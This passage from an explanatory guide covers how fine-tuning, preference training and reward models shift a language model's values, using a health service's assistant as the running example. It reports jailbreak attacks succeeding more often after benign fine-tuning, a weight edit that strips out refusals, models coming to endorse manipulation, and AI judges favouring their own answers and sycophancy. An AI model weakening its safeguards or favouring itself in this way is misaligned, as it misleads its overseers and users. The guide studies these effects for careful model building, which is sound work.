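The two datasets moved the same model in different directions because their answers already leaned in those directions. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for items similar to their 550 questions and classified the stance of each match. In WildChat, 72.3 per cent of the matches were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive.

Of 500 neutral WildChat items the researchers examined, 62 per cent refused to answer or came close to it, and only 38 per cent gave a balanced answer. If that sample is typical, about 45 per cent of all the WildChat items on these topics did the same as the first group. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote the answers, which had a reputation for declining such questions. A local developer who trains a base checkpoint on WildChat to avoid one company's preferences can therefore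 import another's without noticing.

Alpaca's answers came from an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and lean towards agreement, so knowing which company made the source model is not enough to predict what a model will learn from the examples. The health service can use the researchers' method to check any published dataset before training on it. It could write fifty questions about who should decide on treatment, search the dataset for similar ones, and have local people read the answers. If the choice is the patient's alone in most of those answers, a few thousand local examples will have to counteract them.

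### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They compared three methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), SimPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SimPO is similar to DPO, but drops the frozen copy of the starting model and stops widening the gap between two answers once the better one leads by a set margin. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model and a KL penalty.

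The researchers conclude that these methods caused minimal or no drift, which is fair for most of their results but not all. After training on UltraFeedback, the share of neutral responses on abortion fell by 0.05 with PPO, 0.13 with DPO and 0.10 with SimPO. On climate change, however, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, which a user would probably notice.

The changes were small because, in most pairs, the better and worse answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. The researchers call the difference in stance the "value gap". To test whether a larger gap would produce larger changes, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on their topics, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They then trained the models twice, once with the supportive answers marked as better and once with the opposing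 ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose after DPO for two models first trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama 3 (3B), support preferred | Llama 3 (3B), opposition preferred | Qwen3 (4B), support preferred | Qwen3 (4B), opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Climate action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
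| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Fewer than 10,000 prompts could therefore turn a mostly neutral model into a strongly partisan one. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but only partly shifts the model towards a stance it doesn't. The Qwen model fits this description better than the Llama model. When the training pairs favoured opposition to climate action, the Llama model's support fell by 0.40 and opposition became its most common stance. The Qwen model's support fell by almost as much, 0.37, but neutral answers replaced most of the lost support. The same local data can have different effects on two starting models, so a developer should try a small batch of pairs on each candidate before choosing one.

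PPO barely changed the Llama model's stance on immigration, shifting it 0.00 towards support and 0.08 towards opposition. SimPO shifted it 0.15 and 0.02. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and they saw more drift when they reduced the penalty. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate twenty times as high as for the other two methods. A higher learning rate makes each training step larger, which may explain some of DPO's advantage. These results don't show that reinforcement learning can't change a model's values.

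When the health service writes a pair of answers to the hip question, both should therefore contain the same medical facts, in the same tone and at about the same length, but only one should offer to bring the daughter into the decision. The service also needs pairs in which the patient has asked to decide alone and the better answer respects that. Without them, the better answer would always be the one that involves relatives, and the model could learn to mention relatives to everyone.

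### Side effects of the training method

The training objective partly determines how much harmless local examples weaken a model's safeguards. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on mathematics, engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions with six objectives. Two were supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and a third added a KL penalty to ordinary training. ORPO combined imitation of a good answer with a comparison against a bad one. Conditional fine-tuning put a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt. Inoculation prompting explicitly asked for bad behaviour in half the training prompts, in the hope that the model would connect such behaviour with the request and avoid it otherwise.

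The researchers then tried five known tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests, such as asking it to play a character without rules. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, these attacks succeeded at similar rates for all six objectives. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the rates diverged, rising fastest for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5 per cent of the test problems, and 9.3 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. With ORPO, 8.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the model solved only 60 per cent of the problems.

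The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic statements. Agreement rose clearly with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. It did not rise measurably with ORPO or the KL penalty. Training on correct answers to school mathematics had made the models slightly more willing to endorse manipulation, an effect few developers would think to test for.

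The health service's 600,000 tokens fall in the range where these differences appeared, and two or three passes through the examples would take the total well beyond it. But the evidence for any one objective is mixed. Averaged over all amounts of training, attack success on the legal questions ranged from 11.8 to 12.3 per cent across the six objectives, well within the margins of error. On mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest average, at 11.5 per cent, and ORPO the lowest, at 6.8. ORPO and DPO also received unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formulas. It is safest for a developer to test safeguards at the full length of training, because a short trial run can miss the damage.

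### Elasticity: the argument that models spring back

Changes that happen quickly may not last long. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are "elastic": when trained further, they tend to keep what they learned from large datasets and lose what they learned from small ones. Pretraining data is by far the largest dataset, so further training should move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

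Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token at 0.5 takes one bit and a token at 0.05 takes 4.3. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the stored text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so when it compresses a huge dataset and a tiny one together, it saves the most space overall by compressing the huge one well.

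The theorem concerns three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for the later training that gave the model its desired behaviour, and D₃ for a small disturbance after that. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, and its fit to D₂ worsens k times as fast as its fit to D₁, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the two earlier datasets to springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

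For the health service, D₁ might be 5.9 trillion tokens and D₂ the service's own 600,000, which makes k about 10 million. If someone then trained the model on 20 contrary answers, or 6,000 tokens, it would lose about a hundredth of a bit per token on the local examples for every billionth of a bit per token it lost on pretraining text. The local change would begin to wear off while the effects of pretraining remained almost unchanged.

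The theorem's assumptions limit how far we can rely on such a figure. It assumes that the datasets are independent of each other and that the probabilities of possible texts in each follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The authors name the choice of this distribution as their main theoretical limitation. A larger problem is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas real training happens in sequence and the latest data has a much stronger influence than its size suggests. If 600,000 tokens were mixed into 5.9 trillion, they would have almost no effect on the model, yet fine-tuning on that much text clearly changes how a model answers. The theorem leaves out the order of training, which is what makes fine-tuning work, so it can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

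### The resistance and rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues tested for "resistance", the prediction that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on three datasets and saved a version of each model after each third of the training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones, and compared the training losses. Moving back towards an earlier version gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, training the third version on the first one's answers gave a loss of 0.1666, compared with 0.2346 for training the first version on the third one's answers.

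The gap varied widely. In one comparison, the two losses were practically the same, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions also use different texts as targets, so a lower loss could mean that the earlier version wrote more predictable answers, not that the model tended to return to them.

"Rebound" means that a model with more training in one direction falls back faster when someone trains it in the other. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers to risky questions, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive reviews or safe answers started with better scores but lost them faster after a small number of opposite examples. The decline then levelled off, leaving these models with worse scores than those with less initial training. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models, across a range of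 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text. It also appeared in a model with 72 billion parameters and when the researchers used DPO for the second step.

In an appendix, the researchers reversed the order, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the models rebounded as well. This fits a return to pretrained behaviour if that behaviour lies somewhere between the two extremes. But it could equally mean that any recently learned behaviour is easy to reverse, whatever the model learned in pretraining. A simple return to a common starting point also doesn't easily explain why the most heavily trained models ended up with the worst scores.

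### Later tests of the idea

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same reversals but explained them without appealing to compression. In their account, each step of supervised fine-tuning takes the most probability from the outputs that are currently most probable. If a model nearly always gives the desired kind of answer, and in nearly the same words, almost any new training will therefore make those words less probable. The same holds for undesired behaviour.

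In the simplest version of their formula, the backward force at a given point in an answer is −S·A + (1 − S)·B. S is the probability that the model's answer will be of the desired kind. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words in desired answers, and B is the same sum for undesired answers. Both are larger when the probability is concentrated on fewer words. Suppose S is 0.9 and the undesired answers have five equally likely next words, so B is 0.2. If the desired answers have two equally likely next words, A is 0.5 and the force is −0.43. If they have ten, A is 0.1 and the force is −0.07, about a sixth as strong. The new training data adds its own force, which can strengthen the behaviour or weaken it further.

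Local developers should be able to make the habit harder to dislodge by having the service's 2,000 examples raise the subject in many different ways, instead of repeating the sentence "Have you talked this over with your family?" in all of them. Huang and colleagues saw results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of safety training data. Their formula assumes small training steps and a fairly stable relationship between examples during training, so it is most reliable for short runs.

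They also found that after later training had weakened a behaviour, a second exposure to the original kind of data restored it faster than the first exposure had created it. This held for safety, for the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training can cause, and for positive or negative sentiment.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found partial support for the original idea of a return to pretraining. They selected 3,000 of 15,000 harmless training examples in different ways and trained separate copies of two assistants on each selection. One selection contained the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights, and another contained examples that called for moderate changes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model complied with 2.1 per cent of harmful requests before this training, 18.4 per cent after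 training on the first selection and 5.8 per cent after training on the second.

The demanding examples also left the models closer to their pretrained versions. On a measure of distance between answer probabilities, the Qwen model was 0.14 from its pretrained version, compared with 0.18 after the middle examples. Some of this may simply reflect a larger move away from the finished assistant. The researchers argue against that explanation because limiting the size of each step did not solve the problem. But when they tested whether the demanding examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, they found only modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, and only in the last layer.

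The most demanding examples were often very short answers to questions that the assistant would normally answer at length. Hospital records contain plenty of text like this, such as diagnostic codes and yes-or-no entries on forms. If the service later trains its patient assistant on them, the assistant may lose more of its earlier training than it would from the same number of ordinary conversations.

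### When later training leaves a change alone

The experiments on rebound mostly deliberately trained models in the opposite direction, but local developers more often add training on some other subject. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training on five open-weight assistants of 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They compared each model's internal activity on requests for brief and long answers, found the direction that separated the two, and edited the weights to strengthen it. They then retrained the edited models, either with supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions or with reinforcement learning on a different set of prompts. The table shows the average length, in tokens, of the answers to 300 requests for a brief summary.

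| Model | Original | After the edit | After later supervised fine-tuning | After later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR (10.7B) | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

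After the same supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the change completely, Qwen3 lost most of it, and SOLAR lost all of it. All five models saw the same examples, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the data alone. Glass and colleagues also trained unedited models with reinforcement learning. Those models' answers still averaged 95.9 tokens, so the short answers in the last column come from the edit. They report no comparison with unedited models for answer length after supervised fine-tuning, so the further shortening in two of the Llama models may come from the new examples.

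A second edit, which removed the models' refusals, was less durable. It cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent, but supervised fine-tuning raised it back to 61 per cent. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were refusals. They think the two edits differed in durability because the training data contained some refusals but few examples that directly contradicted brevity. This explanation is likely but has not been demonstrated, because they did not vary the share of refusals.

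Later training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit to the weights, even in models whose old behaviour returned almost entirely. These models produced the old behaviour in a different way. Inspecting the edited weights therefore isn't enough to confirm that a change has lasted, and a local developer has to test the model's answers. Glass and colleagues did not compare the durability of such edits with that of training on examples, which is a different method.

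### Why values can move quickly in both directions

The findings on value drift and on elasticity are compatible, because fast learning and fast reversal can have the same cause. Training that raises the probability of a stance from 20 to 80 per cent has to raise its log odds by 2.77, and undoing the change means lowering them by the same amount. If a few thousand examples can make the change, there is no general reason why a few thousand opposite examples couldn't reverse it.

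An expressed stance usually lasts until the model is trained on data that opposes it. The models that Bhatia and colleagues trained mostly kept their stances through training on 61,000 preference pairs, because those pairs contained little that opposed the stances. The stances shifted again when the same researchers used pairs that clearly differed in stance. In Glass and colleagues' models, refusals returned after training that included some refusals. Exceptions such as SOLAR's answer lengths are the reason to test each model separately.

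It is still uncertain whether pretraining exerts a special pull beyond this. The results of Bach and colleagues suggest that it does, while the two-way reversals suggest that much of the effect would occur with any earlier behaviour. What a model learned in pretraining can also matter in ways that its ordinary answers don't show. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models that had seen their pretraining data in different orders gave similarly good answers after fine-tuning, but when prompts were designed to draw out bad answers, those answers were more probable in some models than in others.

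Whoever trains a model last therefore has most of the control over the stance it expresses. With open weights, that can be the local developer, so the hospital's own later updates are the main risk to the change. When the hospital trains the model on new clinical guidelines, it should check them for advice that treats every decision as the patient's alone, and mix in some of its original examples. It should also keep all 2,000 examples, because if the assistant stops mentioning the daughter after an update, the findings of Huang and colleagues suggest that a second round of training on them will restore the behaviour faster than the first round created it.

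## Building a local reward model: how many judgements it takes and what it inherits

The health service can use its 2,000 examples to show its assistant what good answers look like, but not to grade the new answers it writes. It can use a reward model for that. The service could download one that another developer has trained, but it would then be using that developer's standards. To get one that reflects local people's views, it has to collect their judgements and train its own.

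### From a language model to a scorer

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, with a small layer that produces a single number. The other weights start with their old values. The developers then collect questions with two answers each, ask people to mark the better answer, and train the model to score that answer higher.

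The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log p, where p is the probability the formula gives to the judge's actual choice. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

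Suppose the untrained scorer gives 1.0 to an answer telling the man with the broken hip that the choice is his, and 0.2 to an answer that also offers to bring in his daughter. The formula predicts that a judge will prefer the second answer 31 per cent of the time. A local judge does prefer it, so the pair adds −log 0.31, or 1.17, to the training loss. Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the error, 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. After a step of size 1, the preferred answer scores 0.89 and the other 0.31, the predicted probability is 64 per cent, and the loss is 0.44.

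Training on each judgement adjusts the reward model's weights, which also changes the scores of answers that nobody has judged. How those scores change depends on which answers the original language model represents as similar, and this is one way its leanings can enter the reward.

The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores. If 70 of 100 judges prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If they split evenly, the gap is zero, whether the judges don't mind either way or form two groups with strong opposite views. Patients and carers may well disagree about how far relatives should be involved, so the service should look at who chose what before it trains on the totals.

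### What ten reward models had in common with their base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading open-weight reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. It uses exhaustive token search, which finds a model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary. In earlier work, the same group had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

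For a fuller test, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, they scored only words from published psychological dictionaries on these questions. One dictionary lists agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", which are about achieving one's own goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", which are about relationships.

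On the "best thing" questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst thing" questions, which suggests that the scores reflect a kind of evaluation and not just how familiar each model is with the words. The average difference was about two-fifths of the typical spread (an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

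These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary the two families share. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. On the "best thing" questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher on the "worst thing" questions, so those differences may not reflect values at all.

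The contrast between agency and communion is close to the health service's concern about whether advice treats a decision as the patient's alone. But a high score for the single word "family" is weak evidence of how a model would score a 300-token answer that suggests calling a daughter.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The finished assistants showed the same split as the reward models, and so did the versions that had only been through pretraining, so the difference existed before anyone trained the models on preferences.

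They also used the difference between two language models as a reward, which is possible because rewards and answer probabilities are mathematically linked. Each token's score was the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, multiplied by the average of those probabilities so that tokens neither model would use counted for little. To check this measure, they trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure identified those words. When they compared the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens in Llama's favour and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark.

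"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap mostly grew with model size, so a local developer probably can't avoid the inherited leaning by building the reward model on a larger model from the same family.

### How far preference training closed the gap

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own under identical conditions. They started from the same small Llama and Gemma assistants and used rank-32 adapters and two passes through the data. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and took sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and searched its full vocabulary.

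With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions and then persisted. The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training. At 16 comparisons per step, this was after roughly 50,000 comparisons, before the models had seen the whole dataset once. Training a reward model on the same judgements again may therefore do little to remove what it inherited.

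Across the separate runs, the gap between the two base models was smaller with more comparisons, and the source of the data had little effect. The researchers estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

That number does not apply to every model. The reward model the researchers built from Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and the gap had not closed after about 100,000 comparisons. They also found a striking gap between public Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method was designed to preserve the language model's original abilities and may have preserved its leanings as well.

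The evidence has other limits. The controlled runs used only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and all the main tests used one-word answers, although the researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. They tracked only agency and communion through training, and note that correcting many values at once might take still more data.

### What the judgements would cost the health service

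Suppose a local judge needs three minutes to read two answers and choose one.

| Comparisons | Hours of judging | What Christian and colleagues found at about this scale |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 650 | The gap between Llama- and Gemma-based models remained |
| 77,000 | 3,850 | The gap narrowed early, then stayed open |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | The Llama-Gemma gap was mitigated, but Qwen's gap remained |
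| 630,000 | 31,500 | A gap remained in models trained to preserve the original model's abilities |

At 37.5 hours a week, 650 hours would take one person about 17 weeks, and 5,000 hours would take more than two and a half years. Having three people judge every pair, so that the service could see where they disagreed, would triple the hours. A regional health service might manage 650 hours but would struggle to justify 5,000.

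A local reward model may need far fewer than 100,000 comparisons, however. That estimate comes from general-purpose preference data, which was not collected to teach a view about agency or communion. Bhatia and colleagues changed a model's stance on a topic with fewer than 10,000 prompts when the paired answers clearly differed in that stance. They trained the assistant directly, without a separate reward model, but the same principle probably applies. A few thousand pairs about who takes part in a decision should teach a reward model more about that subject than 100,000 pairs about essays and code.

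However, narrow judgements may not change the scorer's other inherited leanings. The service might train its scorer to favour involving the family without noticing that the scorer also favours deferring to the doctor.

Other researchers have built reward models for medicine from small datasets. *GFRIEND* (2025) describes one based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 3,000 pairs of medical answers for training and 500 for validation. Judging all 3,500 pairs at three minutes each would take 175 hours.

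Recording how strongly people prefer an answer can also reduce the number of judgements needed. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between judges as a sign of preference strength and matched standard Bradley-Terry training on one benchmark with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But if the service had to pay several people to judge each pair, measuring their agreement would take more time than it saved.

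The quality of the pairs matters as well as their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on almost all the popular public preference datasets, separately and together, and none did as well as a model trained on its own curated mixture. One common problem is that the answers people prefer often share some feature of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs that isolated features such as length, and the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 per cent of cases. If the local answers that involve relatives are also longer, the service could spend 175 hours teaching its reward model to score long answers higher.

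### Letting a larger model do the judging

A large model from another company could judge 100,000 pairs without taking up any local person's time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. For *RightDiff* (2026), for example, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote reasoned judgements on pairs from public datasets, and the researchers kept about 109,000 whose verdicts matched the existing labels. The health service would have no such labels unless local people supplied them.

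An AI judge may favour answers like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 real questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

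All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was almost as strong when the researchers revealed the models' names, so the judges were probably responding to style or ways of reasoning rather than to the names. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known whose rankings were more accurate.

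Models also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, although that figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers. If the health service adapts a small Qwen model and uses a large Qwen model to judge its answers, the judge may favour the style of answer the service is trying to change.

The same problem can arise when a large model supplies the training examples. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. With Mistral 7B as the small model, GPT-4o and Gemini each tended to favour the version trained on its own answers. Their average bias was 23.6 per cent, equivalent to one judge giving a version a 62 per cent win rate and the other giving it 38 per cent. But the average bias between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was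 practically zero. The problem therefore depends on the pair of models, and a developer can test for it by having a second judge score the same answers.

### Hidden traits and local standards

A judge can also pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the answers it is judging. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a Qwen model that it loved a certain animal, then used it to choose between lists of numbers written by another copy. Training the second copy on those choices made it more likely to name that animal as its favourite. The set-up favoured this effect, because the researchers picked the lists for which the instruction most changed the judge's probabilities.

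Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge's full scores in a standard form of reinforcement learning. They detected a transfer of the judge's preference in 17 of 48 combinations of model, type of text and pair of animals. The effects were small. The shift they use as an illustration changes the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7 per cent. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. This gives the health service a second reason to choose a judge from outside its assistant's family, although such a judge's scores can still openly favour wrong answers.

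Whether those open preferences match local ones varies from place to place. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether an AI had behaved badly in 31 short scenes. Majorities in most countries agreed on some points, but only one of 11 underlying questions got the same majority answer everywhere, and four got opposite answers in different countries. The AI judge chosen for the main study, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the local majority 67.7 per cent of the time. The AI judges did best where people within a country agreed, so some of the mismatch reflects local disagreement. The majorities are also uncertain because each country had only five participants.

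*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared how AI judges and representatives of five African communities rated AI-generated stories. For the Luo stories, the correlation between the AI and human scores was at least 0.82 for all five judges, but for the AmaXhosa stories it ranged from 0.26 to 0.40. For Xichangana, the judges gave scores of 60 to 69 to stories that the representatives rated 24.5 on average.

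The weak AmaXhosa correlations are more worrying than the Xichangana scores, although the Xichangana scores look worse. A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so a judge that was equally generous to every answer would do no harm in training. The weak correlations mean that the judges often rank the stories differently from local people. A reward model trained on those judgements would learn the wrong order, and, as *Jury Duty* (2026) points out, a cultural bias in the judge then carries over into the next cycle of training.

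### Whether written criteria correct the judge

The health service could write down its standards and tell the AI judge to apply them. General criteria made little difference to self-preference in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria, which included accuracy and completeness, self-preference averaged 1.26 places, about the same as with them. But a rule about involving relatives would give a judge much more specific guidance than those criteria did.

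Judge models can favour their own answers even when the criteria are exact. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to about 10 points out of 100. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals, both of which the service would need, were especially prone to the bias.

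Pombal and colleagues found less bias when judges checked criteria than when they chose between two answers. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced it further but didn't remove it. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed also helped. The service could therefore use disagreement to find rules that need rewriting or a human judge.

Written rules also leave open what to do when they conflict. "Involve the family" and "respect the patient's wishes" are both sensible, but they conflict when a patient wants to keep his diagnosis from his daughter, and the list doesn't rank them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that different models applying the same principle agreed 73 per cent of the time on which answer it favoured. A single model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time, so inconsistency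 within each model accounted for much of the disagreement.

The same researchers compared the decisions of an AI judge given the whole list of principles with a simple majority vote of the principles. The two agreed 73 per cent of the time, rising to 78 per cent after the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote others using cases where they had failed. Better wording therefore leaves less room for a judge's own preferences, but still leaves some. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports similar trouble getting small AI judges to apply a rule instead of their own standard for a good answer.

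### Putting the weights in local hands

A more promising approach is to have the AI score separate features of an answer and let people decide how much each counts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scored each answer on each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of the scores. The researchers first estimated the weights from an AI's overall rankings, then changed some by hand.

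Their results show why it is useful to see the weight on each criterion. The AI judge's rankings had given sycophancy a positive weight, even though the judge had been told to follow principles that discourage it. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics outside the training data. In another experiment, standard reward models trained on gender-biased preference labels largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted criteria passed on much less of it.

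In the hip case, local people might give 3 points for accurate medical facts, 2 for offering to involve relatives where the patient would welcome it, and 4 for respecting a stated wish to decide alone. If the man would welcome his daughter's involvement, an accurate answer that offers to call her would score 5, and one with only the facts would score 3. If he has said he wants to decide alone, an accurate answer that respects this would score 7, and one that brings up his daughter anyway would score 3. A carer with no technical training could read these point values and object to them.

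The service would also need fewer judgements. Fitting a formula with ten weights probably takes hundreds of comparisons rather than tens of thousands, because the comparisons only have to determine how much each listed feature matters. But the formula ignores anything the list leaves out, and the AI can misjudge the features that are on it. In the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, the same model scored the criteria, ranked the answers and then learned from the result.

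Local judgements are therefore still necessary to fit the weights and check the scores. With 1,000 pairs, or 50 hours of judging, the service could use half to set the weights and keep half for testing. If the formula picked the locally preferred answer in 80 per cent of the 500 test pairs, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. The service should compare the 80 per cent with how often two local people agree on the same pairs. If they also agree only 80 per cent of the time, collecting more judgements may improve the reward less than finding out what they disagree about.

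## Reinforcement learning with the local reward

Once the health service has a scorer built from local judgements, it can use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward is then local, but the answers still come from a model that someone else trained, and a KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to that original.

### Why the starting model stays in the solution

The formula used earlier to compare starting models comes from a short derivation. For a single question, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, training tries to maximise

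J = Σ q(y)·r(y) − β Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as q becomes more different from p.

1. Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm: J = −β Σ q(y)·log[q(y) / (p(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].
2. The values p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, q\*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The objective becomes J = β·log Z − β Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/q\*(y)].
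3. Training can't change β·log Z, because Z depends only on p, r and β. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between q and q\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. J is therefore highest when q equals q\*.

Each answer's new probability is thus proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). The new odds of one answer over another are the old odds times exp(lead/β), where the lead is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

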